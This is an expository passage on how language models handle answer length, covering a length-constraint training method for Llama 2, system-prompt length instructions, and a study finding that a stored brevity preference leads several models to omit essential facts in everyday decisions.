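One approach is to train models to obey stated length limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does this by adding limits to the prompts in ordinary preference pairs. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 words and the rejected one has 120. The method makes two new examples from this pair. In one, the prompt sets a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, so the 200-word answer is still preferred. In the other, the limit is between the two lengths, say 150 words, and the 120-word answer is now preferred because the other is too long.

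The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on these examples along with the original pairs. It exceeded the length limit on 7.1% of requests, compared with 65.8% for the same model trained on the original pairs alone. A general length penalty during training lowered the rate only to 45%, because it shortened answers without teaching the model to keep to a specific limit. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, the first model still exceeded fewer than 10% of them.

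The model's win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%, mostly because fewer of its answers exceeded the limit, which counts as an automatic loss. Among the answers that stayed within the limit, the rate went from about 13% to 15%. Without a stated limit, the model wrote about as much as before, so the method helps only users who know how long an answer they need.

Developers can also give the model written instructions about how long its answers should be. In 2024, Claude 3's system prompt included an instruction to give "concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough ones to complex or open-ended questions. This comes closer to what the three requests need because it ties length to the question. According to the paper, there was no known systematic test of whether such instructions work.

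User settings are riskier, because a preference that someone states once can apply to every later question. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this risk with 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. For each decision, the user needed two or three facts to choose well. Five models answered with and without a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Two LLM judges checked the answers for these facts, and an omission counted only if both agreed on it.

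| Model | Answers missing an essential fact, no preference stored | With the stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing, so the user had no reason to ask for more. These answers could have included the missing information and still been short. For example, when a user asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included the warning about distance in 23 words.

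Cahyono tried two remedies on a harder version of the test, in which the user also asked the model to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out anything that could change the decision, and to mention any cuts. With this instruction, the models disclosed most of their omissions but restored little of the missing content. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of answers missing an essential fact fell only from 68% to 58%. The second remedy had the model list one to three things the user must know, and only then showed it the stored preference. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than the instruction did.
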